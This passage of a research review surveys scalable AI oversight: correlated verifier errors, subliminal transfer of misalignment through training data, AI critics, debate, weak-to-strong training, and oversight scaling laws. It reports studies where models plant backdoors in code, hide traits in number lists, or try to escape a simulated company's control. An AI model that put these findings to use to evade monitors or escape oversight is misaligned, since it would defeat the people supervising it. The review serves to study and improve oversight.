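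Some of the effect remains after careful controls. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. The analysis allowed for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were. Every checker was still more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself. This could happen without the checker recognising its own work, because a model that misreads a scan once will probably misread it the same way again.

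Errors by strong models can also be harder for any overseer to catch. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had models check difficult mathematics step by step. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were both worst at rejecting errors in Gemini's solutions, which suggests that Gemini's trouble with its own errors was not simply self-preference.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a checker improves a model's final answers. Verifier gain is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right, and a checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The checker then accepts 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so 82% of accepted answers are right and the gain is 22 points. If the checker instead accepts 60% of the wrong answers, the gain falls to 9 points.

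Lu and colleagues tested 37 open-weight models on nine sets of problems and found that checking answers helped least when models checked their own, somewhat more when they checked those of models in the same family, and most when they checked those of other families. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Lu and colleagues suspect that strong models gain little from checking their own answers because they already do so while working. Models in one family wrote phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their answers.

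### Traits that pass through training data

A model can also pick up flaws from another model when it learns from that model's output. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that this can happen even when the output seems unrelated to the flaw.

In their best-known experiment, they instructed a copy of GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered the results so that only numbers remained, then trained a second copy, the student, on 10,000 of these examples. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

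Cloud and colleagues found the same effect with a more worrying trait. They trained a teacher model on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The teacher then wrote lists of numbers, and the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student model trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to ordinary questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a student of a normal teacher. The trait also passed to students trained on the teacher's written solutions to maths problems.

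The effect depended on the two models having the same starting point. When the researchers trained a student built on a different base model, the trait usually didn't transfer. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point, could pass traits to each other. This suggests that the lists carry traces of the teacher's weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, rather than a hidden message about owls that any reader could decode. Only a model with nearly the same weights responds to these traces in the same way.

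A theorem in the paper explains why. Suppose teacher and student start from identical weights, and training on some trait moves the teacher's weights by a small step t. On any given inputs, the teacher's outputs then change by about J·t, where J is a matrix that describes how outputs depend on weights. If the student takes a small training step to match the new outputs, measured by squared error, its weights move in the direction Jᵀ·J·t. The overlap between the two steps is

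t · (Jᵀ·J·t) = |J·t|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are. It moves somewhat towards the teacher's trait unless the overlap is exactly zero. If the two start from different weights, each has its own J, and the guarantee no longer holds. The theorem covers only a single small step, while real training takes many, so the experiments are the main evidence that the effect is large enough to matter.

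All these students imitated their teacher's outputs. Constitutional AI does this in its critique phase, when a fresh model learns from answers that another model has rewritten. If both come from the same base model, the fresh model could pick up a trait of the rewriting model even if every rewritten answer looks harmless. In the comparison phase, the judge only supplies a preference between two answers that the trained model wrote. A preference carries much less information than hundreds of words of text, and the final model learns from a reward model's scores instead of copying the judge. Cloud and colleagues did not test that case, so their results are a reason to be careful with AI ratings from a closely related model, but they do not prove that such ratings transmit hidden traits.

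If ratings pass on a visible bias of the judge, such as a preference for flattery, people can find it by reading the responses the judge rates highly. This doesn't work for the number lists in Cloud and colleagues' study, because they looked harmless to human readers and to the models asked to inspect them.

### Overseers from other developers

The experiments support using a teacher with a different base model from the student's to guard against traits inherited through imitation. The evidence is mixed on whether other developers' models also make better reviewers.

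*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by fresh copies of the same model found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of these with a review by GPT-5.4 raised the share to 56.7%. But this was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from using a stronger model rather than a different one. A lightweight model from another developer did no better than the original model reviewing itself. The study is small and has a single author, who could not verify some of the records of same-model reviews.

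*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 revise each other's solutions to 116 programming problems.

| Author | No review | Reviewed by itself | Reviewed by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |

When the models reviewed each other's drafts, the weaker author improved a lot, but the stronger one did worse because its reviewer replaced working code with faulty code. Both should have improved if the difference between author and reviewer were what mattered. GPT-5.5 also gained 13 points by reviewing its own drafts, so a model doesn't always repeat its mistakes when it checks its own work.

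A weak overseer's errors overlap little with those of a frontier model, but it makes many more of them. If a frontier judge got 80 of 1,000 verdicts wrong, the error rates and correlations that Hossain and colleagues measured imply that a second frontier judge from another company would disagree with about 32 of the wrong verdicts and 32 of the right ones. A small open-weight judge would disagree with about 44 of the wrong verdicts and about 300 of the right ones. Someone would have to check nearly 350 disagreements, rather than about 64, to find 12 more mistakes, and AI judges are used because people don't have time for that much checking.

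None of these studies isolates the effect of training data, because models from different companies also differ in many other ways. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges trained from one base model with different random seeds, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. So using a different base model reduces shared errors, at least among small judges. Goel and colleagues' early results suggest that changing only the architecture may not be enough.

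### Checks from outside the models

The most direct way to correct errors that all the models share is to bring in information that none of them produced. Cuadron and Gupta tested a minimal version of this with agents that worked through chains of 20 coding requests, each building on the last. Without outside feedback, the agents completed 51% of the chains. Their own tests barely reduced the chance of a mistake, presumably because an agent that misunderstands a request writes tests with the same misunderstanding. The agents completed 59% when, after each failed request, they were told only that verification had failed and got one attempt at a repair. Telling an agent which test had failed worked better than repeating that verification had failed.

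The message came from hidden tests based on the original developers' tests, which most projects don't have for new work. People could try out the result and send the message themselves, though this would take some of the time AI oversight was meant to save. They wouldn't have to be very reliable, since the share of projects the agents completed fell by at most two percentage points when the researchers wrongly rejected one in ten correct submissions.

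Human labels on a sample can reveal how much the overseers' errors overlap. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 trusted labels to estimate each judge's accuracy and decide how to combine the votes. They ended up choosing a plain majority vote on all eight sets of factual questions, so the labels did not improve the verdicts. A hundred labels are also too few to measure rare failures reliably. If two overseers miss the same 5.5% of faults, a sample of 100 known faults will contain five or six of these shared misses on average. If they miss the same 1%, there's a 37% chance that the sample will contain none.

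Planting errors provides known faults without anyone having to search for them. A company could plant 1,000 faults, run both overseers, and count how many each misses and how many both miss, which directly gives the correlation between their misses. The method's weakness is the source of the faults. If a model writes them, they will be limited to faults that models can devise. People can also write them or take them from past incidents, but even these may be easier to spot than the faults a trained model produces on its own, as they were for the detector in Wen and colleagues' study.

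## Whether a weaker judge with help can supervise a stronger model

An overseer that shares none of a model's flaws may still be too weak to follow its work. Supporters of AI helpers hope good tools can make up for this. Researchers can't test this directly on models that outperform everyone, because nobody would know the right answers. They instead simulate the problem using a task with known answers and a judge who knows less than the model. They hide the answers from the judge and measure how often she is right with and without help.

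### What a small version of the problem can show

Researchers call this approach sandwiching because the model is more capable than the judge but less capable than experts who can mark the results. One way to measure success is by how much of the gap between judge and expert the help closes. In Bowman and colleagues' chatbot experiment, an early example of sandwiching, the chatbot closed 55% of the gap on the exam questions (18 of 33 points) and 62% on the stories.

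A judge with help should also do better than the model alone. Otherwise developers could use the model's verdict and save the judge's time. Bowman and colleagues' participants also passed this test, beating the chatbot on both sets of questions.

Such experiments can more easily rule out a method than prove it works. A method that fails on today's tasks will probably fail on harder ones. Success is weaker evidence, because the tasks must be ones people can already mark, and the model usually has no incentive to mislead the judge.

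### People with AI critics

The simplest kind of help is a list of possible faults. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI models to criticise short summaries. In one case, a model summarised the setting of a story as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the story takes place in a video game. People who could see the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. They also found the intended flaw 50% more often in deliberately misleading summaries written by other people.

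Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticise. This is encouraging for AI-assisted review, but they found no clear sign that a model's ability to explain flaws was catching up with its ability to tell that an answer was flawed. A reviewer who relies on the critiques won't be told about flaws that the model can detect but can't explain.

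In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train a critic, CriticGPT, to find subtle bugs that OpenAI's contractors had inserted into programs written by ChatGPT. Other contractors reviewed the same kind of code unaided. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program, but CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human-written ones 63% of the time.

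CriticGPT also reported far more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than people did. Critics that made more claims caught more real bugs but also raised more false alarms, and McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance would be best for training. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false alarms. They contributed mainly by deleting its comments, and less often added their own.

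The study compared the quality of reviews but not how long they took. CriticGPT's usual setting produced about four comments per program. Suppose a reviewer needs 50 minutes to read a program's code and five minutes to check each comment. Checking only the comments would take her 20 minutes, but she would have to trust CriticGPT to have found everything important. If she also read the code herself, the review would take 70 minutes.

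A critic can save time more reliably by showing people where to look. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a human rater had called flawless, most of which contained no code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer and the critique, and 24% of the time agreed that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. So to find 24 bad answers, people would have to check 100 that CriticGPT had flagged, or about 400 chosen at random. Part of the difference may be because the critiques persuaded reviewers to be harsher.

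These results cover short pieces of code, not projects with many files. McAleese and colleagues also didn't train a model on the assisted ratings. They warn that a critic could give its human users a new, consistent bias, which could make a model trained on their ratings worse.

### Which kinds of help improve a rater's judgement

A critic may do harm by being too convincing. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns in its section on human-AI complementarity that a rater who is given a persuasive explanation with the answer might always defer to the assistant. Another Google DeepMind team tested which parts of an assistant's output cause this deference.

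In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues had people judge whether individual sentences from Gemini's answers were factually accurate. The test set had 1,918 sentences with labels from careful, expert-quality rating. An AI rater searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about it and gave a verdict on each sentence. The researchers ran the rater 50 times per sentence, took the majority verdict, and measured confidence by the share of runs that agreed with that verdict.

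The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote among several people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI rater's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI rater raised accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tried nine forms of help on the difficult sentences. The only one that significantly raised raters' overall accuracy was showing them the search results and quoted evidence without the AI's reasoning or verdict.

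| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| Two arguments for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict followed it both when it was right and when it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out. Showing them the AI's confidence did not fix this, even though the confidence was fairly accurate. Raters who saw only the evidence had to draw their own conclusions, and a source could still be useful to them even when the AI had misread it. The opposing arguments may have had no effect because raters ignored them. They were twice as long as any other form of help, and the researchers had not trained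 the model to argue both sides.

With evidence and a majority vote, people were right about 84.5% of the difficult sentences, which raised the accuracy of the whole system to 91.3%. Some of that gain may come from practice, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, the accuracy of unaided raters on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped raters, and the full explanation with verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate. An assistant that helps new raters may therefore make experienced ones less accurate.

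This arrangement saves human time because the AI rater handles 85% of the sentences. Human raters managed about 25 ratings an hour on the full set of 1,918 sentences, and 15 an hour on the 280 more difficult ones, for which they were given evidence. At those speeds, collecting 5.5 ratings per sentence would take about 420 hours for the full set and about 105 hours for the difficult sentences. It is unclear whether the evidence itself made people faster, because the two rounds used different sentences.

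Those 105 hours of human work raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points over the AI rater alone, or about 69 more correct verdicts. Each additional correct verdict therefore took roughly an hour and a half, which may be worthwhile for training data that developers reuse many times, but not for every sentence a chatbot writes.

People also never see the AI rater's confident mistakes. Its overall accuracy implies about 236 errors, with about 111 among the 280 difficult sentences and the other 125 in sentences that the system never sends to people. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

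### Debate before a weaker judge

In theory, debate should help a judge more than a single critique because each model has a reason to expose the other's errors. Early experiments mostly used long stories from QuALITY, the reading test in Bowman and colleagues' experiment. Only the debaters could read the story. Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that judges did better with two debaters than in consultancy, where one model argues for an answer. They also found that more persuasive debaters were associated with more accurate judges. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank when the judge could read the story too. Parrish and colleagues had found in 2022 that short debates did not help people answer hard questions of this kind.

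Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested weak model judges on mathematics, code, logic and questions involving images. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller, and sometimes absent, when the judge already had all the relevant information.

The difference makes sense because the two kinds of judge lack different things. A judge who hasn't read the story is missing a fact, which a debater can supply by quoting one sentence. A judge who can see the whole program but can't tell whether it works lacks a skill, and more text about the program may not give her that skill. Experiments with hidden stories are therefore closer to the problem of a reviewer without time to read, and they suggest that a debate could replace some of her reading. They provide less evidence about supervising a model whose work she couldn't judge even with unlimited time.

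*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) tests the harder case. A strong model proposes a solution, and a second copy of that model, the critic, decides whether it agrees and explains why. A weaker model reads the problem, the solution and both sides' arguments, then labels the solution correct or incorrect. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. Earlier studies often assigned the consultant an answer to defend, which made consultancy look worse than it had to. In this study, every model argues for its own conclusion.

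The tasks were 976 programming problems and the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, all with answers that a program could check. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1. For each of the two labels, F1 combines precision (how often the judge is right when she uses the label) with recall (how many of the cases that deserve the label she finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

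Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. If 70% of solutions were correct, a judge that accepted every solution would be 70% accurate, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.41 because it would never identify a wrong solution.

| Task | Debater (problems it solves alone) | Judge (problems it solves alone) | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points |
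| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4, not significant |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2, not significant |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 points |

With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points but remained significant. In all three successful pairs, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. For training, accepting fewer wrong solutions is more useful than rejecting fewer correct ones, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model to repeat it.

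The size of the capability gap didn't determine whether debate helped, since the two largest gaps both produced large gains. Elasky and colleagues explain that for debate to help, the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims. For example, a critic might name an input on which a program fails. A judge that couldn't have found this input can still check the claim by tracing what the program does with it.

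Neither condition held where debate failed. In a review of transcripts with correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Instead, it summarised what the two sides had said. Jain and colleagues' raters made a similar mistake when they deferred to a verdict that came with an explanation.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate. This means the method needs less compute, but also that the exchange of arguments, which the theory of debate relies on, contributed almost nothing to the verdicts.

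In the successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 was also within three points of the critic's, so a developer who trusted the critic could skip the judge and use the critic's labels directly. A separate judge is useful when the critic might be dishonest, but this experiment gave the critics no incentive to lie.

Elasky and colleagues measured accuracy with model judges, so their results don't show whether debate saves human time. They also didn't train any model on the improved labels. Their two conditions are a promising explanation, but five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The puzzles also differ from the code problems in too many ways to separate the effect of the task from that of the models.

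### Training a strong model on weak labels

Developers might not need an accurate judge if a strong model can learn the intended task from inaccurate labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI using small models in place of human supervisors. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on those labels, including the mistaken ones. They also trained the large model separately on correct labels to find the highest score they could expect from it.

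Their measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong model with correct labels − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the strong model with correct labels 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 50%. A student that merely copied its supervisor would have a PGR of zero.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Effect of further methods |
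|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Up to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | Improved by training through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | No improvement from models of intermediate size |

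Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors. Burns and colleagues think this is possible because a large model has already learned much of what it needs in its earlier training, so the labels only have to indicate which task to perform. The supervisor's mistakes also seem hard to copy, since larger students reproduced fewer of them.

The result for preferences is the worst, and it is the most relevant to AI feedback because it concerns training a reward model. If human supervision of much stronger models works like this, ordinary RLHF would lose most of what the models could do well.

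Students also copied more mistakes the longer they trained. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had gone through the data once. On the language benchmarks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. But the researchers needed the correct answers to find that moment, and nobody would have those for a model that outperforms people.

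Burns and colleagues got their best results on the language benchmarks by rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. This raised the PGR for the weakest supervisor and largest student from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method is sensible when the student is right more often than the supervisor. It is riskier when the labels express what people want, because supervision is then supposed to correct a student whose confident predictions contradict them.

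Burns and colleagues point out two differences between their experiments and human supervision, both of which suggest that the experiments are too optimistic. First, a future model will have read a great deal of human writing and may find human errors easy to imitate, whereas the student models in the experiments had little experience of small models' errors. Second, the student models had seen examples of people performing the tasks well during their earlier training. A superhuman model would have no such examples of its best abilities, so weak labels might not bring them out as easily.

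Later research has mostly clarified the limits. On image recognition, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that the performance gap recovered (PGR) dropped steadily as the gap between supervisor and student widened. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proved bounds on the student's errors that depend on the supervisor's accuracy and how well its confidence matches that accuracy. It also showed that, under certain assumptions, a student beats its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) still uses the three training runs and the PGR from 2023.

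The 2026 trial in which Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 is closer to real development. Sonnet 5 got most of the way to the released model's score, but it could see how each attempt scored and try again, while the supervisors in Burns and colleagues' experiments had only their own labels. A good test, if one is available, may therefore make up for a weak supervisor.

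Weak-to-strong training could save human time if models learn as much from quick human ratings as from careful ones, but these experiments did not compare the two. The method also does not help a person who has to approve an agent's next action, because it improves the trained model, not their judgement.

### Several small steps or one large one

A developer could try to cross a large capability gap in stages: a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often this would succeed. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to get past it, and rated both sides with the Elo system from chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

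p = 1 / (1 + 10^((model's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

The chance is 50% at equal ratings. If the model is 400 points ahead, it is 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9%. If the model is 800 points ahead, it is 1 / (1 + 100), or about 1%.

These ratings measure skill at one game, which may grow faster or slower than a model's general ability. Engels and colleagues therefore took each model's general rating from Chatbot Arena and measured how skill in each role changed with that rating. They expected skill to be flat for models too weak to play, then to rise, and then to level off once players could hardly improve, as in noughts and crosses.

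The table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds in each of four games when the final model is 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability and the developer chooses the best number of steps.

| Game | The overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden impostor through group discussion | 13.5% |
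| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The judge's 51.7% success rate in Debate is hardly better than guessing, since a judge who tossed a coin would win 50% of debates. The rate is far higher than in the other games, but an overseer who guesses almost never wins those. In all four games, the chance of success generally declines further as the gap grows.

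Splitting the gap into steps makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose skill at the game rises point for point with general ability. The first column of results below is for an even game, in which equally able players have equal chances. In the other columns of results, the rules give the overseer a 400-point advantage.

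| Number of steps | Even game, 400-point gap | Overseer favoured, 400-point gap | Overseer favoured, 800-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% | 33.3% |

In the even game, a 200-point step has a 24% chance of success, so two in a row have about a 5.8% chance, compared with 9.1% for a single 400-point step. Smaller steps help only if the overseer has an advantage over a model of similar ability. Engels and colleagues find more generally that one step is best when the game is even or favours the supervised model. When the game favours the overseer, more steps help as the gap in ability grows.

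In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, overseers gained more from general ability than the models they were watching did, so the best number of oversight steps rose with the gap in ability between them. In Backdoor Code, the attackers gained more, and two steps were best only over a middle range of gaps. More able attackers were more likely to write backdoors that worked, but they didn't hide them better.

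Burns and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in training. Putting two models of intermediate size between the weak supervisor and the strong model improved the results on chess puzzles, where a wide gap did the most harm, but brought only small gains on the language benchmarks and none on preferences. Developers should therefore not assume that a chain of gradually stronger overseers will work just because each step looks manageable.

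The exact percentages deserve little weight. Engels and colleagues measured single games and calculated the results for chains of them, assuming that the fitted trends continue and that a failure at one step doesn't affect the next. They also told the models to play the villain, which may differ from how a model would behave if it wanted to escape oversight. Finally, they treated a model as trustworthy once its overseer had won, but catching one backdoor doesn't show that the model will supervise its successor honestly.

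A chain like this would save a great deal of human time, since people would supervise only the first model and models would supervise the rest. But all the overseers in these games were models, so the ratings don't measure how large the first step, from a person to a model, would be, or how much an AI critic or a page of evidence would reduce it.
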